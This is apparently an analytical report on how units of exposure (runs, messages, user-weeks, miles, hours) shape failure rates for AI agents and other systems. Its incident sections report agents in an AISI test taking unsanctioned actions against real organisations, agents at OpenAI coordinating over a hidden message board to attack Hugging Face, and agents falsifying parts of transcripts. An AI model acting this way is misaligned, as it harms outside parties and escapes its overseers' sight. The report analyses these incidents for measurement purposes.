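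In November 2026, Ruiqi Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the problem is general. For METR's curve with a slope of 1, suppose each task has a constant hazard λ, and λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average of e^(−λt) over all tasks is then h / (h + t), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Tasks whose hazards never change can therefore produce exactly the same curve as tasks that differ only in difficulty.

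Zhao extends this to tasks whose hazard rises or falls. Suppose the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve with shape k, while the tasks differ in difficulty by any amount. A log-logistic horizon curve with slope β can then arise from any k of at least β, but from no smaller k. If the slope is 0.8, the hazard within tasks may fall slightly, stay constant or rise steeply. Similarly, in Hamilton's fits, a fitted κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks that had constant hazards but differed in difficulty, the Weibull fit gave 0.53, lower than the typical value that had led Ord to change his mind.

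Differences in difficulty also make the horizon ambiguous. Zhao cites a model by Jonas Moss that distinguishes the success rate on a typical task of a given length from the average success rate over all tasks of that length. Switching from one to the other changes the 80 percent horizon by about a factor of ten.

### Running the same task twice

Testers can separate the two explanations, within limits, by running each task more than once. Suppose a task of length t has a constant hazard λ. Two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt), which is also the probability that a single run succeeds on a task with the same hazard and twice the length. This holds for every task and therefore for the average, so if all hazards are constant, the share of one-hour tasks that an agent solves twice in a row equals the share of two-hour tasks that it solves in a single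 run.

The matching single-run task is less than twice as long if the hazard rises and more than twice as long if it falls. In Zhao's model the factor is 2^(1/k). The next table applies this factor to a hypothetical agent with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8.

| Hazard within each task | Shape k | One-hour tasks solved in one run | One-hour tasks solved in both of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
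| Falling | 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 50% | 43% |

A rising hazard makes two runs of the same task agree more often. If the hazard rises steeply within a single task, the chance of success drops sharply from near-certain to near zero as length increases. The overall curve can slope gently only if that drop comes at very different lengths for different tasks. At any one length, the agent then solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

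Failures of METR's agents cluster somewhat by task, just as a chat model's failures can cluster by conversation. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs of a task had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if runs were independent.

Zhao applied the method to both public releases of METR's results. The older release, TH1.0, has 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, and the newer, TH1.1, has 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. They share 155 tasks, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. After exclusions, 33 models remained in the older release and 20 in the newer. Zhao estimated 1/k for each model, with a 95 percent interval. A value above 1 means that the hazard decreases over the course of a task.

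No interval lay entirely above 1, so the repeated runs do not support the claim that hazards fall. For the strongest models, those with a 50 percent horizon of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay entirely below 1, which suggests a rising hazard.

| Runs and tasks used | Strongest models with a rising hazard, TH1.0 | Strongest models with a rising hazard, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
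| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks on which people were timed | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The middle row guards against server faults that runs may share when they start together. Such faults make runs agree for reasons unrelated to the task, and extra agreement looks like a rising hazard. The bottom row weakens the result most. METR estimated the human time for some tasks without timing anyone, and in the newer release the evidence for a rising hazard disappears when those tasks are left out. This could be a loss of precision, because fewer tasks give wider intervals. But the typical estimate of 1/k across all eligible models also differed, at 0.78 for timed tasks and 0.98 for estimated ones.

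The analysis also depends on assumptions that METR's data cannot test:

- Runs from different batches must be independent once the task is fixed.
- The spread of difficulty must be the same for short tasks as for long ones.
- Decisions to rerun a task or discard a run must not depend on how the agent did.
- The horizon curve must really be log-logistic.
- A two-hour task must behave like a one-hour task that continues for another hour.

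Zhao calls the last of these the prefix assumption. Without it, "rising hazard" may only mean that difficulty grows faster than human time, so that a two-hour task is more than twice as hard for an agent as a one-hour task. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so more data of the same kind would not settle the question. The work is also new, and Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, which he then checked. The central identity is easy to verify by hand, but no one else has yet repeated the estimates from METR's data.

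### Tests that vary the length of the task

For *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) built 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, divided into four length classes. They ran ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, three times on each task with each of two control programs, for a total of 23,392 runs. The next table gives success rates with the simpler program.

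| Model | Up to 5 minutes of human work | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes | 120 minutes or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 93% | 85% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 90% | 79% | 67% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 48% | 22% | 34% |
| Average of all ten | 76% | 60% | 51% | 52% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success rates fall faster with task length than they would if errors were independent. For Qwen3 30B, they assume that a task in the third class is four times as long as one in the first, which gives a predicted success rate of 0.758⁴ = 33 percent. The observed rate is 22 percent. But tasks in the third class take people at least 30 minutes and tasks in the first take at most five, so the ratio is at least six. A ratio of six gives a prediction of 19 percent, slightly below the observed rate.

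For the strongest models, success falls far more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate per minute of human work would imply. Tasks in the longest class take at least 24 times as long as those in the shortest. At a constant rate, DeepSeek V3's 93 percent success on the shortest tasks would fall to 17 percent or less on the longest, but it achieved 80 percent. A rate measured on the short tasks would therefore have overstated the risk of failure on the long ones more than fourfold.

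The reason appears to be that human time is a poor measure of an agent's work outside software. Khanal and colleagues also scored partial completion from 0 to 1. In software, the average score fell from 0.90 for the shortest class of tasks to 0.44 for the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that take people as long need 15 to 25. An hour of human work is therefore a different amount of exposure in each field, and a horizon measured on software tasks may be misleading for office work.

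Long tasks can also be harder from the start. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it completed the first subtask rose from 1 percent in the shortest class of tasks to 25 percent in the longest. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign that errors persist from one step to the next. An equally good explanation is that long tasks begin with harder subtasks, since failing the first subtask has little to do with how long the rest of the task is.

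Steps look like a more natural unit, because the agent actually takes them. With steps in place of tokens, the formula for compounding errors in chat models gives p^H as the probability of completing H steps, where p is the success probability of each step. The number of steps an agent can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show how small gains in accuracy per step compound. At 99 percent accuracy per step, an agent gets through 69 steps half of the time, and at 99.9 percent it gets through 693. A rise of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times as long. But in the paper's measurements of long executions, accuracy per step was not constant, and models sometimes corrected their own mistakes. Both findings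 contradict the formula's assumptions, so it cannot be used to predict success on long tasks from a p measured on short ones.

Mittal (2026) claims in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that the formula holds. The study analyzed 10,664 attempts by nine models, most of them old or small by 2026, at synthetic tasks with up to 32 operations. A constant probability per step fit the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

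The headline projections do not follow from the formula. Mittal takes an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42 percent success over 8 steps and 24 percent over 100. But 0.61⁸ is about 2 percent, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is about 3 in 10²². No single per-step reliability gives both projections, since 42 percent over 8 steps implies 0.90 and 24 percent over 100 steps implies 0.986.

Mittal's raw results are more useful. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal each one. If every link had the same risk of failure, the success rate on 16 links would be the square of the success rate on 8.

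| Model | Success on 4 links | Success on 8 links | Success on 16 links | Square of the success rate on 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 7% | 13% | 0.5% |

The three larger models did worse on 16 links than a constant risk per link predicts. Differences in difficulty between chains cannot explain this, because a mixture of easy and hard chains would make success fall more slowly than predicted. The later links must have been riskier, or something else must have stopped the longer runs. Badly formatted tool calls, which Mittal found in 21 percent of attempts and more often in long ones, could be one such cause. The percentages are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 attempts. That is enough data to make the drop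 for Qwen2.5-72B convincing, but not enough to fit a curve.

Mittal offers a different figure as evidence of rising hazard: average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long attempts to 44 percent in the last third. But this average can fall while hazard stays constant, because it includes attempts that have already gone wrong, while hazard counts only those that have not. For example, if an agent has a constant 5 percent chance of going wrong at each of 12 steps and never recovers, the share of correct steps falls from 88 percent in the first third to 58 percent in the last.

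Mittal also gave models the same operations either one per turn or all in a single prompt. Success started lower with the single prompt but fell with the number of operations at about the same rate. Success fell faster when the model had to work with a shortened history. The number of dependent operations seems to matter more here than the number of turns or tokens, although shortening the history also removed some of the model's own earlier work.

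### All k runs must succeed

Customers may also care whether an agent that succeeded today will succeed on the same task tomorrow. Testers measure this with *pass^k*, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed, whereas *pass@k* is the probability that at least one does. Two invented agents, each with a 60 percent success rate, show how far the two measures can diverge. Agent A always solves the same 60 percent of tasks and never solves the rest, while Agent B has a 60 percent chance on every task.

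| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 60% | 60% |
| At least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) | 60% | 99% |
| All five runs succeed (pass^5) | 60% | 8% |

Agent B is better if someone can check the results and keep a good one, and agent A if each run takes effect immediately and the customer knows which tasks to give it.

τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests, introduced pass^k. Khanal and colleagues cite its result for GPT-4o on retail tasks: 61 percent for one run and 25 percent for eight. If every task had the same 61 percent chance, all eight runs would succeed only 2 percent of the time, so this agent lay somewhere between A and B.

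The 25 percent applies to eight runs of the same task. If eight customers bring different requests drawn at random from the same mix, the probability of serving all of them correctly is 0.61⁸, or 2 percent, because success on one request doesn't make the next any more likely to be easy. An operator who used pass^8 to estimate this probability would overestimate it by a factor of about 13. Pass^k is the right measure for a job that recurs in the same form, such as a weekly report.

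Requiring several successes also shortens the time horizon. Zhao cites work by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which all four of four runs succeed half the time. It was on average about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than METR's usual horizon. With a constant hazard rate, it would be four times shorter.

### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of how consistently agents behave. The Princeton University team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, file handling and reasoning, and 26 from the airline part of τ-bench. The team left out the other 24 airline tasks, which contained errors such as wrong answer keys.

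Each model attempted each task five times. The team turned off random sampling where the provider allowed it, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. It also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail at random 20 percent of the time, and changed the format of the data that tools returned. Afterwards, each agent rated its own confidence, and another model checked the agent's actions for rule violations.

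The results feed into twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of its success rate an agent keeps when tools fail, formats change or the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and separates successes from failures, plus a score that combines the two |
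| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

An overall score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from it because an average would hide rare catastrophes. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. Unlike a plain failure rate, it gives more weight to a wrongly deleted database than to a sorting error.

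Over 24 months of releases, success rates climbed but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed on repeat attempts. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in every run but in a different order. Tool failures and format changes had little effect, but rewording the request still lowered the success rate of many models. The newest models broke fewer rules and their confidence matched their success rates more closely, but on GAIA they were no better than older models at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

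The finding that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, needs care because of how the study measures outcome consistency. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, the task scores (2p − 1)². With five runs, the possible scores are:

| Successes in five runs | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, and its consistency score drops when it begins to succeed sometimes. Rabanser and colleagues designed the metric this way to keep reliability separate from ability, and they suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. But a weak model may also score well simply because there are many tasks it never solves. Pass^k avoids this by counting only repeated success, though it therefore mixes consistency with ability.

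The paper is inspired by safety engineering, including the aviation target of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours, but none of its metrics has a time unit. It describes SIL 4 as a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵ but gives no unit, and the figure matches neither the per-demand nor the hourly range in IEC 61508. With 130 baseline runs per model on τ-bench and 825 on GAIA, the study could detect only failures that are common by engineering standards.

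Rabanser and colleagues also note that their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, that each model ran with only one control program per benchmark, and that a language model judged safety. They add that setting randomness to zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. They recommend that the required reliability depend on whether a person checks the work. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary on the project's website, contrasts coding assistants, whose output a programmer reviews, with customer-service agents that act on their own. It calls a 90 percent success rate with unpredictable failures unacceptable for the customer-service agents.

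## Records from deployed systems and incidents: messages, users, runs and miles

Testers choose the tasks and the number of attempts in a controlled test, but in deployment users decide what to ask and how often. The operator learns of a failure only if someone detects it. The unit of exposure for deployed systems depends partly on what the operator already records, such as messages, weekly users, runs or miles.

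### Users and messages in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT's weekly users and the share of messages that show signs of mental distress.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
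| Suicidal planning or ideation | 0.15% | 0.05% |

These figures describe the state of users. They are not failure rates, since ChatGPT may have responded well to all of these messages or badly to many of them.

The two figures in the last row have different definitions. The user figure covers only explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal ideation. If both had the same definition, the user figure would probably be more than three times the message figure, because widening the user definition or narrowing the message definition would increase the ratio.

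The user figures are higher because one conversation with signs of distress is enough for a user to count, even if the rest of that person's messages that week are about cooking. The ratio between the two figures also indicates how concentrated the messages are. If users send m messages a week on average, those who show signs of distress send an average of

m × (share of messages ÷ share of users)

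messages that contain such signs. With an invented average of 50 messages a week, that is about 7 messages for psychosis or mania and 10 for emotional attachment. If the 0.01 percent of messages with signs of psychosis or mania were instead spread at random, about 0.5 percent of users would send at least one in a week, seven times the published share. This is the clustering that makes the conversion from queries to conversations uncertain, with people in place of conversations.

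False alarms can inflate the share of users flagged more than the share of messages. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of such rare conversations. Suppose its method wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 ordinary messages. This would add 0.001 percentage points to the share of messages, a tenth of the published figure for psychosis or mania. But if one flagged message were enough for a user to count, and users sent 50 messages a week, the same error rate would wrongly flag about 0.05 percent of users, most of the published 0.07 percent.

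A weekly share doesn't determine the yearly share either. With an unchanging user base, 0.07 percent a week means 0.07 percent a year if the same people show signs every week, and 3.6 percent if different people do each week. Some users show more than one kind of sign, so adding the three categories would count them more than once.

To get from these figures to a failure rate, an analyst can treat each message with signs of distress as a demand on the model to respond safely. Then

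failures per message = share of messages with signs of distress × share of those that get a bad response

OpenAI reports what share of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, but not what share of those ChatGPT responds to badly. It reports only how much bad responses declined. It estimates that an update in October 2025 reduced undesired responses in real traffic by 65 percent in difficult conversations about mental health and in those about self-harm and suicide, and by about 80 percent for emotional reliance. These estimates are compatible with very different failure rates. If ChatGPT had previously responded badly to 20 percent of messages with signs of psychosis or mania (an invented figure), failures fell from 20 to 7 per million messages of all kinds. If it had responded badly to 2 percent (also invented), they fell from 2 to 0.7 per million.

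OpenAI's test results cannot fill the gap, because the tests in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again consist of deliberately difficult cases, not average production traffic. The next table compares the test results in the announcement with the estimated improvement in real use.

| Area | Undesired responses in tests, August model | October model | Reduction in tests | Estimated reduction in real use |
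|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | About 80% |

In two of the three areas, even the relative improvement was smaller in real use than in the tests. A developer who applied the test's 89 percent reduction to the August failure rate in production would therefore have expected about a third of the failures that the 65 percent estimate implies.

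### Repeated code per user-week

A study by GitHub (2021) measured how often its programming assistant, Copilot, failed by repeating code from the model's training data. Copilot suggests code while a programmer types, and nearly 300 employees used an early version in their daily work during a trial. The study covers the 453,780 Python suggestions they received up to May 7, 2021, over 396 *user-weeks*, which are calendar weeks in which a given person used Copilot on Python code.

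An automatic filter found 473 suggestions that overlapped with the training data for at least 60 words, counting punctuation marks as words. An average line has about ten. GitHub's researcher set aside near-repeats of other cases, which left 185, and then removed 144 that were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or common ways of doing a common job. The study calls the remaining 41 recitations.

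GitHub reports one recitation every 10 user-weeks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 13 weeks. The same 41 cases amount to one in about 11,000 suggestions. An average user-week contained about 1,150 suggestions, so a regular user would get a recitation several times a year, even though the rate per suggestion looks negligible.

Both rates leave out repeats. If Copilot offered a passage and then offered nearly the same one again after the programmer typed a comment, the study counted one event. GitHub also estimates that about 17 percent of everything the filter finds would be recitations. That would be about 80 of the 473 cases.

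| Unit | Repeats left out | Repeats included |
|---|---|---|
| User-week | One in 10 | One in 5 |
| Suggestion | One in 11,000 | One in 5,700 |

The first column is more useful to a company worried about copying someone else's code into its product, because suggesting the same passage again adds little risk. But GitHub planned to display a notice whenever a suggestion matched the training data, so a programmer would see the notice again each time a matching suggestion was repeated.

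A user-week is also an uneven amount of exposure. GitHub could not identify people who worked on Python only part of the time, so someone who wrote a little Python in a week counted the same as someone who wrote it all day. Copilot also recited code mostly at the beginning of a file, when it had little specific context, and once proposed starting an empty file with a widely used software license. A programmer who starts many small scripts would therefore see more recitations per suggestion than one who spends the week in a large program. The number of new files might predict recitations better than weeks or suggestions, but the study does not report it.

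### One incident or 700

With agents, a single event can involve many actions and runs. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, describes a cybersecurity test it ran in July 2026. In some runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet. The counts below follow from AISI's figures, assuming each run used a single model.

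| Count | Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Five other models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 | 122 |
| Runs with an unsanctioned action | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 | 19 |

Across all seven models, 8 percent of runs contained an unsanctioned action, and there were 16 such actions per 100 runs. But rates varied widely by model, from 21 percent of runs for Mythos 5 to 3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the overall rate doesn't describe the risk of using a particular one. A different mix of models would also have given a different overall rate.

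AISI warns that the 19 cases were not separate incidents, and traces most of them to a single sustained line of activity by one agent. It also handled all 19 as one security incident, so the numerator can be 19, 10 or 1.

Counting runs has the advantage that each run has a clear start and end. However, the 122 runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. If the runs had been independent, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 8 percent rate would extend from about 4 to 15 percent. The rate also comes from a test in which AISI had allowed internet access and disabled filters against misuse, and in which some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within its limits.

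The choice of numerator matters even more for an incident at OpenAI the same month. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

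Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58 percent, the probability that an agent already on the board joined the attack. Among all the agents OpenAI launched, the share that joined was at most 3.5 percent, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. If the unit is the whole operation, there was one failure, and the denominator would be the number of comparable operations OpenAI has run.

A security team preparing for such an attack needs to know that it may face 700 agents at once. An insurer asking how often a test leads to an attack on an outside company has only one event to work with, because the 700 agents didn't decide to join independently. Agents on the board shared information and assigned one another work. If the correlation between any two of the 1,200 agents' decisions on whether to join were 0.1 (an invented figure), the 1,200 agents would provide about as much information as ten independent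 ones, after correcting for clustered samples.

A constant failure probability per agent is unlikely to predict the next incident of this kind well. An operator who assumed 3.5 percent would expect about 35 attackers among 1,000 new agents, but there might be none if the agents could not communicate and hundreds if they could.

### Crashes per mile

Disputes over units go back further in transport than in AI. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its crash rates alongside a benchmark for human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

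| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Both columns count crashed vehicles. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash and two crashed vehicles in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes and 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A Waymo car that travels 100 miles and hits someone else's car also has a rate of 1 per 100 miles, because the other car's miles are not in Waymo's total. Comparing that rate with the human rate of 0.5 crashes per 100 miles would make Waymo's cars look twice as likely to crash as equally safe human drivers.

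This mistake is easy to make because national statistics often give the number of crashes. In 2022, US police reports covered about 5.9 million crashes and 10.5 million crashed vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If the ratio of crashed vehicles to crashes were the same for injury crashes in Waymo's cities, a benchmark that counted crashes instead of crashed vehicles would shrink Waymo's reduction from 82 to about 68 percent.

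Waymo rejects injured people per mile for its comparison, partly because the rate would depend on the size of its fleet. If a Waymo car injures two people in a collision with a private car, the fleet has two injuries over one car's miles, but if both cars belong to Waymo, the same two injuries count over two cars' miles. Collisions between Waymo cars become more common as the fleet grows, so the rate per mile falls even if no car drives more safely.

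The risk per mile also varies by place. The human benchmark for crashes with any injury is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore excludes human driving on freeways from the benchmark and weights the rest according to where its own cars drive. This adjustment for the operational profile is possible because the states publish estimates of how many miles people drive in each area.

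Waymo's serious-injury rates are based on very few crashes. Its figures imply 3 in all, compared with 58 expected from the human benchmark. Austin and Atlanta had none, which Waymo reports as a 100 percent reduction in each city. When no event occurs in n million miles, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/n per million miles. For Austin, with 21.1 million miles, the limit is 0.14, a little below the human benchmark of 0.17. For Atlanta, with 8.6 million miles, it is 0.35, well above the benchmark of 0.22. The Atlanta record alone therefore doesn't show that Waymo has a lower rate of serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

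Even inverting a rate, from crashes per mile to miles per crash, can mislead. Waymo quotes a research checklist that compares two pairs of vehicles. In one pair, the distance between crashes rises from 750,000 to 1 million miles, and in the other from 250,000 to 500,000. Both gain 250,000 miles, but the first improvement prevents 25 percent of crashes and the second prevents 50 percent.

### Deaths per boarding and low-mileage drivers

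Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measure the safety of air travel in deaths per passenger boarding, which Fortune (2025) contrasts with deaths per mile or per flight hour. Fortune reports that they found one death per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. MIT News reports that flying has become about 39 times safer by this measure since 1968–1977.

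A boarding exposes a passenger to one takeoff and one landing, however far the airplane flies. If the latest risk per boarding applied equally to every flight, there would be one death in about 7 billion passenger-miles on 500-mile flights and one in about 70 billion on 5,000-mile flights. An airline that replaced its 500-mile flights with 5,000-mile ones would improve its rate per mile tenfold without making any flight safer.

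The choice of unit also affects travel decisions. A traveler can fly 2,000 miles directly or change planes halfway. If risk is proportional to miles, the two routes are equally safe. If risk is the same for every flight, the route with a change is twice as risky. If some of the risk comes from cruising and some from takeoff and landing, the route with a change is riskier, but less than twice as risky.

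Janke (1991), in *Accidents, Mileage, and the Exaggeration of Risk*, argues that comparing people by accidents per mile exaggerates the danger from groups who drive little, such as teenagers and the elderly. The comparison assumes that someone who drives twice as far has twice as many accidents, and Janke found that this didn't fit the data.

One reason is that people who drive little do much of their driving on busy city streets, while people who drive a lot do more of theirs on freeways, where each mile is safer. The next table shows two hypothetical drivers of equal skill, each with 6 accidents per million miles in the city and 1 per million on freeways.

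| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles a year | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of miles in the city | 90% | 20% |
| Accidents per million miles | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Accidents per year | 0.017 | 0.040 |

Driver A has almost three times as many accidents per mile as Driver B but fewer than half as many per year. A licensing authority that used the rate per mile would judge A the worse driver, although the two would do equally well on any given road.

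Switching to a rate per driver doesn't remove the problem. *Analysis of Accident Rates by Age, Gender, and Time of Day*, based on a 1990 US travel survey, calculates accident rates per mile, per licensed driver and per person. It treats the rate per mile as a direct measure of risk while driving, and the other two as measures of how much a group contributes to total accidents. If two groups have the same risk per mile, the group that drives less will have a lower rate per driver.

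The same bias could arise with Copilot. Someone who uses it only to start new scripts receives few suggestions, but a high share of them come at the beginning of a file, where recitation is most likely. That person's recitation rate would be high per suggestion but might be low per week, even though they use the same model as everyone else.

### Missing failures, missing uses and changing use

Most records contain only the failures that someone detected. GitHub's filter could not find copied passages of fewer than 60 words. AISI discovered its incident because general security monitoring detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI then began to audit past tests for similar behavior it might have missed. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated.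 A small share of the relevant activity was also missing from the researchers' data.

If an operator detects half of all failures, the true rate is twice the recorded one. The recorded trend can also be wrong. If the operator improves its monitoring and detects 80 percent, the recorded rate rises by 60 percent even though the system fails as often as before.

Human driving records have the same gap, and here researchers have estimated its size. Waymo uses an estimate that police never learn of 32 percent of injury crashes, and it raises the human benchmark for any injury to compensate. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, for which it reports no suitable estimate.

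Sometimes the failures are known but the amount of use is not. Waymo would like to compare its cars with unimpaired human drivers. Police reports can identify crashes that involved alcohol, but reliable local figures for the miles people drive drunk or sober are hard to produce, so neither group's crash rate has a firm denominator. For the agents at OpenAI, both the incident count and the measure of exposure are incomplete. The Decoder reports METR's view that independent researchers would need to search training data to determine how often similar incidents occurred during training. Comparing that count with the one from the July test would also require the number of training runs or another measure of exposure.

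Records also combine periods in which the system and its use differed. After the trial, GitHub changed Copilot to require a minimum amount of content in a file before making suggestions, which would have prevented some of the 41 recitations. OpenAI warns that its estimates of distress may shift materially as its definitions, methods and users' behavior change. A rise in the share of messages with signs of distress could therefore come from any of the three.

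Waymo's injury rate shows how slowly a cumulative average responds to new data. The rate was 0.71 per million miles in Waymo's previous edition, which had data through March 2026, and 0.67 three months later. The percentages in the two editions imply about 156 injury crashes in the first 220.6 million miles and 183 in 271.3 million. If Waymo did not revise the earlier count, its cars had about 27 injury crashes in the 50.7 million miles between the editions, or 0.53 per million. That drop from 0.71 is much larger than the drop in the published average, but it could be due to chance, because with only 27 crashes the 95 percent interval runs from 0.35 to 0.77.

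The human benchmark also fell between the two editions, from 3.91 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo recalculates it to match where its cars drive, which changes as the service expands. A target such as "80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers" therefore allowed 0.78 crashes per million miles in one edition and 0.75 in the next.

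## How the unit decides which targets are reachable and which systems pass

### Image classifiers and industrial safety levels

In 2020, the best image classifiers ranked the right label first for nearly 90 percent of images in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, and among their top five guesses for more than 95 percent. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, compared these results with the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 and found that they passed under one of the standard's two columns and failed under the other.

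An error rate of a few percent per use falls within SIL 1, the lowest level, which allows up to one failure in ten demands. Lohn places both measures at that level, although a first-guess error rate slightly above 10 percent exceeds that limit. When failures were counted per hour, the classifiers reached no level at any useful speed. The loosest hourly limit in Lohn's comparison of industries is 10⁻³ failures per hour, for minor aircraft functions. A classifier that fails on 1 percent of images would meet that limit only if it processed at most one image every ten hours.

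Lohn also calculated how accurate a classifier would have to be if it classified ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. Dividing each industry's loosest hourly limit by 36,000 gives the permitted error rate per image.

| Standard | Loosest limit per hour | Permitted error rate per image |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 10⁻³ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| IEC 61508 (SIL 1) | 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Cars (ISO 26262) | 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

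The aviation limit corresponds to an accuracy of 99.999997 percent. A classifier with a 1 percent error rate would make 360 errors an hour.

Some error rates for AI are now much lower. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol breaks its policy on sexual content in 0.07 percent of ordinary responses. This failure differs in kind from mislabeling a photograph, but the rate is a useful example of a good current one. A classifier that failed on 0.07 percent of images would meet the per-demand limit for SIL 3. At ten images a second, it would still make 25 errors an hour, which is 25,000 times aviation's loosest limit and 2.5 million times the hourly limit for SIL 1.

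Lohn admits that treating safety levels as failure rates oversimplifies the standards. Aviation's software levels, for example, specify development work and no failure rate. The levels also apply to a whole function, and designers can build a reliable function from less reliable parts. Under the car standard, two sufficiently independent parts at level B can together meet level D, the highest. An image classifier therefore doesn't need to reach 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ by itself if the rest of the system catches most of its errors.

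### A chat service at SIL 1

The invented chat service from earlier, with 40 queries per conversation-hour, shows how far apart the two columns can be. If each query counts as a demand, the service qualifies for SIL 1 as long as it fails on fewer than one query in ten. At that limit, it would fail four times per conversation-hour, or once per ten-query conversation.

The hourly limit for SIL 1 is 10⁻⁵. At 40 queries per hour, that is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per query, which is 400,000 times stricter than the per-demand limit for SIL 1. A service that failed on slightly fewer than one query in 10,000 would meet the per-demand limit for SIL 4, the highest level, but its hourly failure rate would be almost 400 times the limit for SIL 1.

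The factor of 400,000 comes from the demand rate. The two columns agree at one demand per 10,000 hours, as the chip maker Analog Devices also notes in an engineering blog. The chat service gets 400,000 queries in 10,000 conversation-hours.

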